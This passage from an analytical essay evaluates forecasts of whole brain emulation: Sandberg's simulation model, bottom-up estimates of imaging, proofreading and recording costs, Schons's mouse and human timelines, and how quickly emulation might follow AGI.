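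The comparison with biology is weaker than it looks. In a brain, physics produces the behaviour of the proteins, whereas an emulation at the level of proteins has to compute it. Emulations could therefore stay more expensive than brains even if computers became very efficient. The point about budgets is sound, but it matters mainly after computing prices stop falling. If budgets grew by 2 per cent a year, they would be 2.7 times larger after 50 years, while on the roadmap's commercial trend the computing that a fixed budget buys grows as much in under three years. After prices stop falling, a growing budget is the only way left to reach the requirement, and emulation would eventually arrive in some of the scenarios where it otherwise never does.

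Past prices are a poor guide to the ceiling on computing power per dollar. In the median scenario based on the newer data, a dollar in 2100 buys 7.7 × 10²⁰ MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The 90 per cent range runs from 10⁹ to over 10⁴⁶ MIPS. At the top of that range, a dollar would have to buy hundreds of kilograms of matter, all computing at the quantum-mechanical limit that Sandberg cites in a footnote. The median ceiling based on the older data is tens of billions of times lower, even after adjusting for their different unit.

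The exponential version of the model puts emulation 51 years later than the S-shaped version, even though exponential growth has no ceiling. A single exponential has to fit the whole historical record, including the slow early decades, so it misses the acceleration after 2000 that the S-shaped curves capture. Emulation always arrives eventually in the exponential version, but usually in the next century. A steeper exponential would meet the hardware requirement sooner, and the date would then depend on scanning and neuroscience. Sandberg was reluctant to choose a steeper curve because a forecaster who can decide where the trend bends can get nearly any rate of progress.

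Sandberg's units also don't match those in the roadmap, the source of his requirements. He writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS, which he equates roughly with simulating proteins. But level 7 in the roadmap takes 10²⁶ operations per second, which is only 10²⁰ MIPS. The description may just be loose, and only the program itself could settle this. If the program did compare operations per second with MIPS, its computing requirements were a million times too high, and hardware should be ready decades sooner and be the bottleneck much less often.

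### Requirements left out of the model

The model sets the arrival year at the last of three dates, so its accuracy depends on whether those three cover every requirement that could cause a delay. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argued that most forecasts of emulation cover only a fraction of the technologies it depends on, and that slow progress on one of the others could delay it. His criticism of forecasts in general also applies to this model. Adding a requirement can delay the arrival year or leave it unchanged, but can't bring it forward.

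Several requirements that each seem minor can together lower the chance of emulation by a given date as much as one major requirement. Suppose that emulation also needs five technologies that the model omits, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being ready by 2064, independently of the others. The chance that all five are ready is 59 per cent, so an even chance of emulation by that year would fall to about 30 per cent.

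Sandberg's defence is that he modelled broad abilities and left open which technologies would supply them. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, for example, names tiny probes for gathering neural data as one of the two most uncertain factors. His model has no term for probes, but its wide neuroscience range could include a delay caused by missing probes. This defence works only if the range is wide enough, and he chose it by judgement. Alstott would have forecasters describe the network of technologies in detail and look for slow branches. He reports that even noisy forecasts of the network's parts can reveal those branches.

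Sandberg and Bostrom were more relaxed in the roadmap, where they saw no obvious bottlenecks because the technologies mostly develop in parallel and progress in one encourages progress in the others. They added that a field that falls behind reduces demand for its neighbours' results, and therefore their funding. The 2014 model includes neither effect, but Sandberg suggested that a better version would let scanning and neuroscience speed each other up.

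The budget also covers only computers, not scanning or electricity. Sandberg estimated energy use separately and found that most first emulations would need much more power than a living brain, and a few would need more than the world's electricity production. Including these costs would delay many of the dates. Running the emulation slowly would bring them forward, because at a thousandth of natural speed it needs a thousandth of the computing power. That has the same effect as raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion, or 19 years of progress on the commercial trend.

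### Starting the research a year later

The model can be used to answer one kind of question about a different past, though Sandberg did not use it this way. The following estimate, which is simple arithmetic on his published shares, assumes that funders hesitated and the industrial effort on scanning and neuroscience began a year later in every scenario, while computing followed the same course.

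A one-year delay postpones arrival by the full year if scanning or neuroscience is last, and has no effect if hardware is last by a year or more. For a short delay, arrival therefore slips on average by the length of the delay multiplied by the share of scenarios in which hardware is not last. That share is 44 per cent on the newer data, so a year's delay moves the mean arrival date by about 5 months. On the older data it is 68 per cent, which gives about 8 months. With the plain exponential, hardware is nearly always last, so the delay has almost no effect on the mean date.

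These averages cover only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. The shares must cover the same scenarios, since on the older data hardware fails in 51 per cent of all scenarios but is last in only 32 per cent. A late start cannot turn a success into a failure in this model, because only hardware can fail permanently.

Long delays push back the arrival year more than this rule implies, because the research can replace hardware as the bottleneck. Four invented scenarios, treated as equally likely, illustrate the effect of moving the start by ten years.

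| Hardware ready | Scanning and neuroscience ready | Arrival | Arrival if research starts 10 years later | Arrival if research starts 10 years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2070 | 2070 | 2080 | 2060 |
| 2055 | 2060 | 2060 | 2070 | 2055 |
| 2062 | 2055 | 2062 | 2065 | 2062 |
| 2080 | 2045 | 2080 | 2080 | 2080 |
| | Mean | 2068 | 2073.75 | 2064.25 |

Hardware is last in half of these scenarios, so the rule for short delays predicts a shift of five years in either direction. But late funding shifts the date more than equally early funding. The later start delays arrival by 5.75 years on average, because in the third scenario it uses up the seven years of slack and then adds three. The earlier start brings arrival forward by only 3.75 years, because in the second scenario hardware soon becomes the bottleneck. On Sandberg's main data, a ten-year delay must likewise push the date back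 by between 4.4 and 10 years on average, and a ten-year head start can bring it forward by at most 4.4.

A different history of chips would move the hardware date instead. If the whole computing curve ran a year late and research kept to its schedule, the mean arrival date would slip by one year multiplied by the share of scenarios in which hardware is last. That delay is nearly 7 months on the newer data and about 4 months on the older. With the exponential, it would be close to the full year. The arrival date can therefore look sensitive to neuroscience funding or almost unaffected by it, depending on how one fits a curve to past computer prices.

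The roadmap gives a reason to think that the research dates also depend more on how history went. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the required technologies by what drives their development. Mass-market demand funds faster computers whether or not anybody wants to emulate a brain. Microscopy and computational neuroscience depend on research grants and niche uses, and have less money, less steady funding and smaller groups. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks or inferring a synapse's function from its image, have hardly any use outside brain emulation, so a single funder's decision could shift their dates by years.

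### What the model assumes about history

All of these shifts are part of total dependence on history. With inputs held fixed, the model would show zero dependence whatever the truth was, because the program simply takes the latest of a scenario's three dates, and the past can affect the result only through those dates. Sandberg assumed this independence to keep the model simple, so his results are not evidence for it.

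The middle half of the simulated dates spans 27 years, but this range doesn't measure how much the arrival date depends on luck, because most of the random draws represent something else. The level of detail that an emulation needs is an unknown fact about brains that would be the same in every rerun of history, so drawing it at random represents ignorance. The budget depends on people's decisions, and the computing curve depends on both decisions and unknown physical limits.

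The neuroscience term doesn't separate luck from ignorance about how hard the problem is. Sandberg says it depends on research funding, how well the chosen methods happen to suit the brain, and some luck and skill, and he covers all of these with a single standard deviation of 30 years. That could combine 24 years from ignorance and 18 years from luck (the squares of independent standard deviations add, and 24² + 18² = 30²). It could equally be all ignorance, in which case neuroscience would take the same time in every rerun of history and we don't know how long. The model's output would be identical in both cases. Sandberg described the exercise as little more than a combination of his own guesses, useful because others can see and change them.

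### The assumptions of 2014 and what came after

No one appears to have rerun the model with newer data. Duettmann and Sandberg (2023) chaired a workshop in Oxford and wrote afterwards, in *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, that they knew of no comprehensive evaluation of the field since the roadmap. Parts of the model can still be compared with what has happened.

The hardware for a fairly detailed human emulation may already exist. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a moderately complex one would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the company xAI built to train AI systems. On the roadmap's commercial trend, even a billion-dollar project could not afford the hardware for level 5 until 2049. Much of the difference comes from Zanichelli and colleagues' simpler model, which gives each neuron five compartments, or about 4 × 10¹¹ for the whole brain, compared with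 the roadmap's 10¹⁵. If updating a compartment takes about the same amount of computation in both, that alone reduces the requirement more than 2,000-fold, equivalent to some 21 years of progress on the commercial trend. Whether hardware is still the bottleneck therefore depends on whether five compartments per neuron are enough, which no experiment has settled.

Sandberg also counted only processing, since he expected storage to be sufficient many years earlier. The speed of moving data has turned out to be more of a problem than storage capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues now think the main constraint is moving data between memory and processors, and among processors. The roadmap's own data already showed that the time to fetch something from memory was improving only tenfold every 19 years. If memory speed is the main constraint, a hardware date based on processing prices is too early.

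The scanning method has changed less than the computers have. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, still call electron microscopy the most successful way to map neural wiring, as the roadmap had assumed. Opinions on the pace differ widely. At the 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, thought it feasible to scan every synapse of a human brain within a year for less than $100 million, and discussed uploading one within five years. At the same meeting, Sandberg remained cautious and described progress since 2008 as gradual but significant.

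The assumption about when research starts is now the most out of date. In 2026 Schons still wrote that success depends on a concerted effort to industrialise the whole pipeline of neuroscience, which is still scattered across academic laboratories. By that description, Sandberg's shift to an industrial effort hasn't happened, and 12 years of his 30-year window have passed. If every year in the window was equally likely at the outset, the expected start has moved from 2029 to 2035. By the arithmetic for short delays, those six years would make the mean arrival date between two and three years later, though this is a rough guide when the delay varies between scenarios.

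Starting the research late would delay emulation more if hardware is no longer the likely bottleneck. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) lists as a key insight that neither hardware nor algorithms are the main barrier to better brain models. This concerns today's models, mostly of small animals, and a human emulation that has to track proteins could still be held up by hardware. But if five compartments per neuron are enough, hardware will rarely be the last requirement met, and each year's delay in starting the research will postpone emulation by nearly a year instead of five months.

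## Estimates built up from present technology and costs

Sandberg drew the time needed for scanning and neuroscience from ranges he had chosen by judgement. Another way to forecast emulation is to estimate its cost. A forecaster lists the tasks, finds out what each costs today on a small piece of brain, scales those costs up to a whole brain, and estimates when somebody could afford the total. Zanichelli and colleagues gathered many of the necessary prices and speeds in 2025, and Schons estimated dates for mouse and human emulations in 2026.

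The arithmetic for each task is simple:

cost = amount of work × price per unit

time = amount of work ÷ (number of machines × speed of each machine)

The hard part of these estimates is setting the prices. Many are based on work with a cubic millimetre of tissue or less, and some are falling fast. Other tasks can't be priced because nobody can yet do them on a useful scale.

### Imaging with electrons

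To map a brain's wiring, researchers have to trace axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals. The thinnest are about 50 nanometres wide, so laboratories want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels.

For electron microscopy, technicians stain the preserved brain with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes the cell membranes visible. A diamond knife then cuts the tissue into sections 30 to 40 nanometres thick, and a machine collects them in order on a tape or a silicon wafer. The microscope sweeps a beam of electrons across each section and builds an image from the electrons that bounce back or pass through. The fastest commercial model splits its beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side.

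In bursts, that model captures 3.6 billion voxels a second. After allowing for sample changes and downtime, Zanichelli and colleagues count on only 100 to 200 million. At the higher figure, twenty microscopes would image a mouse brain in about four years:

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 2 × 10⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

A project led by the Allen Institute suggests that the calculation above is optimistic. It has two of these microscopes and five years to image up to 10 cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 machines, about three times the machine time in the calculation above. One advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again.

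Cheaper machines may work just as well. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes four old electron microscopes that a team at Princeton rebuilt for about $500,000 each. At that price, $100 million would buy 200 machines. At the speed the team projected, they could image a mouse brain in about eight months and a human brain in 1,667 years.

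### Imaging with light

An ordinary light microscope blurs together details less than about 250 nanometres apart. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians soak a preserved slice in chemicals that form a gel throughout it, then break down the tissue's internal structure so that it can stretch. When they add water, the gel swells like the filling of a nappy and carries the proteins apart with it. Further rounds of gel expand the tissue more. After 16-fold expansion, a detail 20 nanometres wide measures 320 nanometres, which is large enough to make out with a light microscope.

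In 2025 Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach, in a method called LICONN, to trace all the neurons in a small piece of mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopists do. They could also label particular proteins in the same tissue, including some that mark a synapse as excitatory or inhibitory. Another label revealed gap junctions, direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopes usually miss. But imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours, and at that rate one microscope would need almost 400 years to image a whole mouse brain.

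Faster microscopes exist, but most of them resolve less detail, so the tissue has to be expanded more. Its volume grows with the cube of the expansion, so 24-fold expansion produces 13,824 times as much material to image. Collins and colleagues combined published microscope speeds with published expansion methods to estimate how long one microscope would take to image a mouse brain. Two designs that rely on 24-fold expansion would take 155 and 227 years. A third resolves finer detail and might need only 4.5-fold expansion, in which case it would take 4.7 years. These microscopes would cost $300,000 each, so $100 million would buy 333 of them, which could in principle image a mouse brain in five days.

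Nobody had built these combinations. The team behind the fastest microscope had imaged part of a mouse brain at twofold expansion, which was too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites (a neuron's input branches) and synapses. Nobody had a proper method for cutting the tissue into blocks that fit under a microscope, before or after expansion. The problem gets worse with size, since a human brain expanded 24-fold would be over 3.5 metres long.

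### Tracing, proofreading and barcodes

After imaging, software aligns each section with its neighbours and marks which parts of the images belong to each neuron. A common type of program starts from a point inside a cell and spreads outwards until it reaches a membrane. It makes "split" errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and "merge" errors, which join two neurons together. Even rare errors matter because axons cross so many sections. An axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 sections if each is 20 nanometres thick. Software that made a split error on average once in every 100,000 sections would still break about four in ten such axons.

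People then correct the errors. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a large mouse neuron. At $10 an hour, the rate for outsourced proofreaders, correcting the mouse neuron costs at least $400. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price from a commercial service at $500 to $1,000.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, automates much of this proofreading. It proposes many ways of joining the fragments into whole neurons. A neural network trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions then scores whether the branches and curves across a large stretch of each proposed neuron resemble those of a real one. The system rejects implausible joins that a person would otherwise have to find. In a preprint, its developers reported an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, though this was on high-quality electron microscope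 images.

Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. The nonprofit E11 Bio uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 proteins into brain cells. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and fills with the corresponding proteins. After expanding the tissue fivefold, technicians stain it for a few of the proteins, take images, wash out the stain and repeat with the next few. Software can then recognise two fragments as parts of one neuron because they carry the same combination of proteins, even across a gap of hundreds of micrometres. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than with a single colour.

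Eighteen proteins, each either present or absent in a cell, allow 2¹⁸ (262,144) different barcodes. A mouse brain has 70 million neurons, so an average of about 270 would share each barcode, and the software would still need their positions and shapes to tell them apart. Getting barcodes into the cells is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches between 5 and 20 per cent of cells in the brain, but mapping the brain requires reaching nearly all of them.

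### The price of a neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, a figure that Schons gives for creatures such as fruit flies and Zanichelli and colleagues give for larval zebrafish. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the price would have to fall to roughly $10 per neuron for a mouse and $0.01 for a human.

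The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 38 years, a 165-fold drop, or tenfold every 17 years. Proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, so on that trend a mouse neuron would not reach $10 until about 2060. If PATHFINDER cuts the proofreading cost 80-fold, it would fall to $12.50 at once, a drop that would take more than 30 years on the earlier trend. Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would also be a sharp break with the past, because a hundredfold fall in five years is about seven times faster than the old rate.

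The trend is unreliable because it combines different species, whose neurons differ greatly in size. Averages within one brain can also mislead. The cerebellum holds about 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, but the expensive examples people quote are mostly large cells from the cortex. Multiplying the price of a cortical neuron by 70 million gives $28 billion to $70 billion, which is probably far too high.

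### How the mouse estimate fell

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons, twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons remembers concluding that brain emulation was absurd. By 2026 he thought the map might take about five years and cost $100 million. He credited the reduction to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER.

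Proofreading made up at least 95 per cent of the 2023 bill, so most of the savings must come from proofreading. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours to proofread. Without the 84-fold improvement, it would take 625 million hours, which at $10 an hour comes to $6.25 billion, close to Wellcome's lower figure. That match suggests the speed refers to hours of human work. If so, the remaining proofreading would cost about $74 million and occupy about 750 people full time for five years.

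With PATHFINDER alone, a first mouse connectome would still cost between about $280 million and $550 million. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate by 84 leaves $83 million to $250 million, and the electron microscopes cost another $200 million to $300 million. Later in his essay, Schons himself estimates that the first would cost in the low hundreds of millions, and further ones tens of millions once the equipment exists. Getting the first down to $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging, and expansion microscopy is the main hope for that.

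However, these savings may not combine. PATHFINDER's result comes from electron microscope images, and images of expanded tissue look different. Barcodes work in expanded tissue, but they reduce the same proofreading cost as PATHFINDER, so the 84-fold and eightfold gains can't simply be multiplied. The cheap version of the project needs either a PATHFINDER that works on expanded tissue or barcodes that reach almost every neuron.

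| Method | Demonstrated | Still projected for a whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | Imaging and automatic tracing of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with over 1,700 axons corrected by hand as of January 2025 | 500 times the volume |
| Expansion microscopy (LICONN) | Tracing of a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, with correction by hand | 500,000 times the volume, much faster microscopes and a way to cut the tissue |
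| Protein barcodes | Eightfold better tracing in a hundredth of a cubic millimetre | 50,000 times the volume, with barcodes in nearly all neurons |
| PATHFINDER | 84-fold faster proofreading, reported in a preprint | The same gain throughout the brain and on other kinds of image |

Expansion microscopy dates from 2015, eight years before Wellcome's estimate. New evidence in 2025 showed that people could trace every neuron in expanded tissue, that barcodes made the tracing more accurate, and that software could do much of the proofreading. These findings changed the price estimate by a factor of 70 or more within three years, without any comparable change in the field's money or staff. Judging whether other people would soon have made the same inventions requires historical evidence.

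The low estimates also predate the high ones. *Rosetta Brains* (2014) proposed labelling neurons with molecular barcodes and reading the barcodes inside the tissue. It estimated that, once the basic molecular methods worked, mapping a whole mouse brain would take three years and cost $10 million to $20 million, mostly for microscopes. Wellcome's 2023 figure was over 300 times higher. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) then quoted $7 million per mouse connectome after an initial outlay of $10 million, provided that barcodes removed the need for proofreading. The low estimate had barely changed since 2014, and it still depended on barcodes that worked throughout a brain. Adding up a method's costs while assuming that it works gives a low number, so a forecaster should also factor in the probability that it doesn't.

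### From a mouse to a human

Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by multiplying that of a mouse connectome by 1,000. The first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions, at today's prices for microscopes and storage. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's and, by Collins and colleagues' figures, 2,400 times the volume. Imaging and storage depend on volume, so a factor of 1,000 is somewhat low for them. Proofreading depends on the number and length of the neurons.

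If twenty electron microscopes can image a mouse brain in four years, a human brain would take 192,000 microscope-years, or 19,200 microscopes running for a decade. Collins and colleagues give a price of $4 million for a slightly older model with 61 beams. At that price, the microscopes alone would cost $77 billion. Expansion microscopy looks far cheaper in theory. A billion dollars' worth of the fastest design would image a human brain in under four years, if it works at 4.5-fold expansion.

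Storage could then cost more than the microscopes. Collins and colleagues calculate that 18-nanometre voxels at one byte each would take up 206 exabytes (billions of gigabytes), or $2.3 billion of hard disks at 2023 prices. Zanichelli and colleagues assume 10-nanometre voxels at two bytes each, which comes to between 2,000 and 2,800 exabytes, or $22 billion to $31 billion at the same disk prices. A compression method that shrinks electron microscope data up to 128-fold could bring that below $250 million. Storage could therefore be a large or a negligible part of the budget, depending on how much detail the tracing software needs and how well the compression works on a whole brain.

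Barcodes may not scale to humans. Neurons have to make the barcode proteins while alive, so scanning a person this way would mean sending viruses into nearly every cell of a living brain. A mouse project could succeed with barcodes while a human project still needed software like PATHFINDER.

These differences lead to widely varying dates for the map. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that a low-cost human-scale connectome could be less than ten years away if tracing software improves as fast as microscopy. Collins and colleagues, writing in the same year, thought expansion microscopy might make one feasible in about 25 to 50 years, though they called even that estimate highly uncertain. They focused mainly on the physical steps, such as cutting the swollen tissue, which better software would not make easier.

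### Recording what the neurons do

Recordings of neural activity, which modellers need to set the numbers in their equations, are much further behind than wiring maps. One measure of progress is the number of neurons recorded at once multiplied by the number of readings taken from each per second. In the 1980s, Schons writes, electrodes could follow about five cells at 200 readings a second, or 1,000 in total. Microscopes can now follow a million mouse neurons. At the rate Zanichelli and colleagues report, two images a second, that gives 2 million readings a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would require 14 billion readings a second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human.

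If the improvement since the 1980s continued at the same pace, laboratories would reach the mouse figure in the early 2070s and the human one around 2110. Zanichelli and colleagues put the gain since 2008 at roughly a hundredfold, a faster pace that would bring the dates forward to about 2058 and 2084. Even those dates are probably too optimistic. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single cells only within 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the surface, and much of a mouse's brain lies deeper. Electrodes can go deeper but damage the tissue they pass through.

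Schons expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s, decades before either trend would allow a full recording. His forecast therefore depends on the plan to study small animals to learn how structure relates to function. He calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks a series of studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show how much data it needs.

Present technology also falls short in measuring chemical signals. Many neurons change their behaviour in response to neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that spread through the tissue and affect whole groups of cells. Researchers have fluorescent sensors for roughly 12 to 15 neuromodulators and small signalling proteins, but mouse brains contain between 500 and 850 different peptides, about half of which are classical signalling peptides.

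### Computing and memory

Computing is one of the smaller costs. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, takes up 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory and needs one to ten million operations a second. He estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest of these neurons would run on about 20 GPUs and a human brain on 20,000. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, the GPUs for a human brain would cost $800 million, a few per cent of his budget for the whole project.

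Published estimates of the processing needed to emulate a mouse brain differ. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 0.1 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second), while their web summary gives 5 to 10. Both put the memory needed at one to two terabytes, and the web summary puts it at one to three petabytes for a human. Memory is the tighter limit, since a current high-end GPU can do the arithmetic for a simple mouse model but holds only 288 gigabytes. Storing a mouse model would take four to seven of these GPUs, and storing a human one would take 3,500 to 10,400. Much more detailed neurons, like those in Sandberg's model, would multiply all of these requirements.

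Schons also points out that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as a worm has. If computing power were what held emulation back, somebody should have built a good emulation of a worm decades ago.

### Money and people

Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues count at most 5,000 more in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. They believe that in such a small community, one person's presence or absence can profoundly shape the field's direction. They offer this claim about total dependence on history as an impression and don't test it.

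Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate that the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, spread over many small academic grants. They give no breakdown, and the total must depend heavily on what counts as basic. If the figure is right, a $1 billion mouse emulation would cost as much as two years of this spending, and a $20 billion human emulation as much as 40 years. On these estimates, achieving emulation by a given date depends on someone deciding to spend far more than anyone has so far.

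Funding decisions can help or hinder this work. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started a $150 million programme to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains. One of its larger projects, a $33 million Harvard-led effort to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, was apparently set back when the agency's priorities changed in early 2025, although the technical work seems to have continued without NIH money.

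### Schons's dates and their error bars

Schons begins with an animal that has fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish. He thinks $100 million could pay for an industrial pipeline to scan and record several of these animals, and that a well-validated emulation could follow in three to eight years. His other estimates assume this succeeds.

| Target | Cost | Date | With his error bars |
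|---|---|---|---|
| Brain with under a million neurons | About $100 million | About 2029–2034 | None given |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten years later, at ten times the cost |
| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s, at ten times the cost |

He calls these budgets and timelines optimistic, and all the error bars point towards later dates and higher costs. His figure for a human emulation is hard to reconcile with his $100 billion for a first human connectome, because an emulation needs more than the connectome. It makes sense only if prices keep falling before the 2040s, or if a generic emulation needs less than a complete human map.

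The order of the steps makes this forecast more sensitive to delays than Sandberg's. In his model the three technologies advance side by side, whereas Schons's stages follow one another:

arrival = time for the small animal + time for the mouse + time for the human

A one-year delay in emulating the fly or the zebrafish delays every later stage by a year. Funding strengthens this dependence, since Zanichelli and colleagues expect a working mouse emulation to trigger massive investment in a human one. On this account, a funding decision about zebrafish in the 2020s could shift the date of human emulation by about as much as it shifts the zebrafish date. The effect would be smaller if people started the human work early or used a larger budget later to make up the lost time.

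Missing activity data probably account for most of the uncertainty about the date. If researchers can predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, they won't need complete recordings of brain activity, and a human emulation in the 2040s is conceivable. Otherwise, they will have to wait for recording methods that may not exist this century. Cheaper scanning does not help much, because scans of dead brains don't record activity. Experiments on small animals will show whether the prediction works for a fish or a fly, but a mouse has kinds of neurons that they lack, and researchers could check predictions in a mouse only near the surface of the brain or around an electrode.

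The rules by which synapses change are another large unknown. Some connections strengthen within minutes, while axons and dendrites grow and retract over days or weeks. Mapping a brain destroys it, so nobody can map the same animal before and after it learns something. Researchers would have to compare many animals with different experiences, or watch small patches of living tissue and hope the rules hold elsewhere. Zanichelli and colleagues think the field still largely cannot track these structural changes reliably. Schons's date is for a model that includes these changes, so a forecaster who would accept a model with fixed connections should expect an earlier date.

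He also mentions that neurons might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Imaging time grows roughly in proportion to the number of labels, so going from 20 to 200 could multiply much of the scanning cost by ten. The LICONN team found a possible way to avoid this when they trained software to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the structural image alone. If that works for many proteins, only a sample of the tissue would need every label.

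The labels also show why a forecast needs more than the price of a map. Suppose that in one history, electron microscopes and PATHFINDER bring a mouse connectome down to $10 per neuron, and that in another, expansion microscopy and barcodes reach the same price in the same year. A forecast based only on price would give both histories the same arrival year. But researchers in the second would also know where many of the proteins are, and they might work out how structure relates to activity years sooner. If they did, the arrival date would depend on history even with the price held fixed, unless the forecast also took into account how many proteins the maps record.

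## Forecasts that assume advanced AI comes first

Schons's forecast of the late 2040s assumes that people do most of the research. Nearly every stage needs their labour, from tracing neurons to designing the next experiment. Suppose again that the neuroscience needs 17,000 person-years of work, which would take 500 people 34 years. AI systems doing the work of 100,000 researchers would finish it in about two months, if nothing else delayed them. Changing this one input can take decades off a forecast, so many recent forecasters expect AGI first and estimate how long after it emulation will arrive.

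Some laboratory steps would take time even if AGI did the research. Neurons take months to grow in a dish, and a preserved brain has to soak in chemicals for weeks. How soon emulation could follow AGI depends mainly on how long such steps take.

### The wait after AGI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* broadly accepts Schons's dates for emulation in a world without AGI, but predicts that AGI will arrive before emulation does.

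On this account, AI would take over the digital work, especially tracing neurons. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. After AGI, that labour would cost almost nothing. The memo's appendix estimates that the computing would cost $0.5 million to $5 million. The top figure looks too low, because the slower of its two tracing methods needs 100 times as many operations as the faster one. That would raise the cost to over $50 million, which is still far less than the billions of dollars for microscopes.

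The physical steps mostly have to follow one another:

| Step | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons respond and change | 3–6 months, or 6–12 if simulations help little | Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature |
| Trial on mice | 2–4 months | Scanning a brain, running the model, checking it against behaviour and correcting mistakes |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Preparing and imaging the tissue |

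The shortest times for the steps add up to seven months and the longest to 20. The memo's author rounds the best case to six months, assuming that simulations mostly work, everything succeeds the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment. The author thinks more than 12 months is likelier, and a cautious team might want to try monkeys before a person. The memo's summary gives "several years", which is longer than the steps can explain unless a good deal goes wrong.

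The memo's six or 12 months also start later than the word AGI suggests. The memo removes the non-physical obstacles by assuming superintelligent AI, meaning AI far better than people at research. AI that only matched good scientists would presumably make the same mistakes they do. If superintelligent AI came several years after AI of that kind, part of that time would have to be added to the six or 12 months.

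### Steps that equipment can shorten

By the memo's estimate, 16,000 microscopes of a fast type that nobody has yet built would image a human brain in a year. With 64,000, imaging would take three months, and doubling that number would save only another six weeks. Chemical preparation takes at least several weeks regardless of the number of microscopes.

The human scan would also require 64,000 microscopes, built in the six months or so before it starts. Manufacturers now produce a few hundred comparable research instruments a year, so they would need to work hundreds of times faster. The memo's author thinks factories could do this while biologists study the neurons, and expects the supply of cameras, lasers and precision stages to limit how fast they can go. Much of the six-month figure therefore depends on industrial capacity rather than neuroscience.

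Money can't make neurons mature or animals learn any faster. To find out whether a model learns the way a mouse does over three months, researchers need a mouse that has spent three months learning. They could record such mice in advance, but only if they already knew what to record.

The largest unknown is how much work the first step would take. For each measurement, a laboratory would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it, wait, preserve it and read out its molecules. This kills the cell, so each neuron can be measured at only one moment. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

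Past work gives only a loose idea of which number is right. Researchers worked out the classic timing rule for one kind of synapse from roughly a hundred recordings, and fitted models of single signalling pathways to a few thousand. No one has tried to learn all the rules for even one type of neuron. If the human brain has 1,000 types of neuron and each needs 1,000 measurements, a million measurements would be enough. But if the rule depends on the types of both neurons at a synapse, there are a million possible pairs. At 1,000 measurements per pair, that makes a billion measurements, which would cost $50 billion to $100 billion at the memo's prices.

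Laboratories can grow many batches at once, so adding batches mostly costs money. The work takes longer when scientists need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Ten such rounds, at one to three months each, would take 10 to 30 months on any budget.

Simulating a synapse molecule by molecule might replace some of the rounds. A simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms could lower that cost, and AI could speed up the work of inventing them. The six-month case depends on such simulation succeeding, with real neurons serving mainly as a check.

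### Why the gains may not multiply

Schons expects AI to greatly speed up some parts of the work, but he doubts that the gains will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. For example, a project might take 20 years, with 12 spent on analysis and design and eight on growing, cutting and imaging. An AI that did the analysis and design instantly would cut the project to eight years, and a much smarter AI would not shorten it further.

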